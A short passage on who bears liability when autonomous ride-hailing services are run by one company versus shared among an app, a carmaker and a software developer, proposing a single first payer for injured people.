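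When one company owns the cars, runs the software and employs the remote assistants, an injured person knows whom to sue. Unclear liability is a greater concern when a ride-hailing app, a carmaker and a software developer share the service, because they can blame each other. They could resolve much of this before launch by naming one company to pay injured people first and divide the costs with its partners later.
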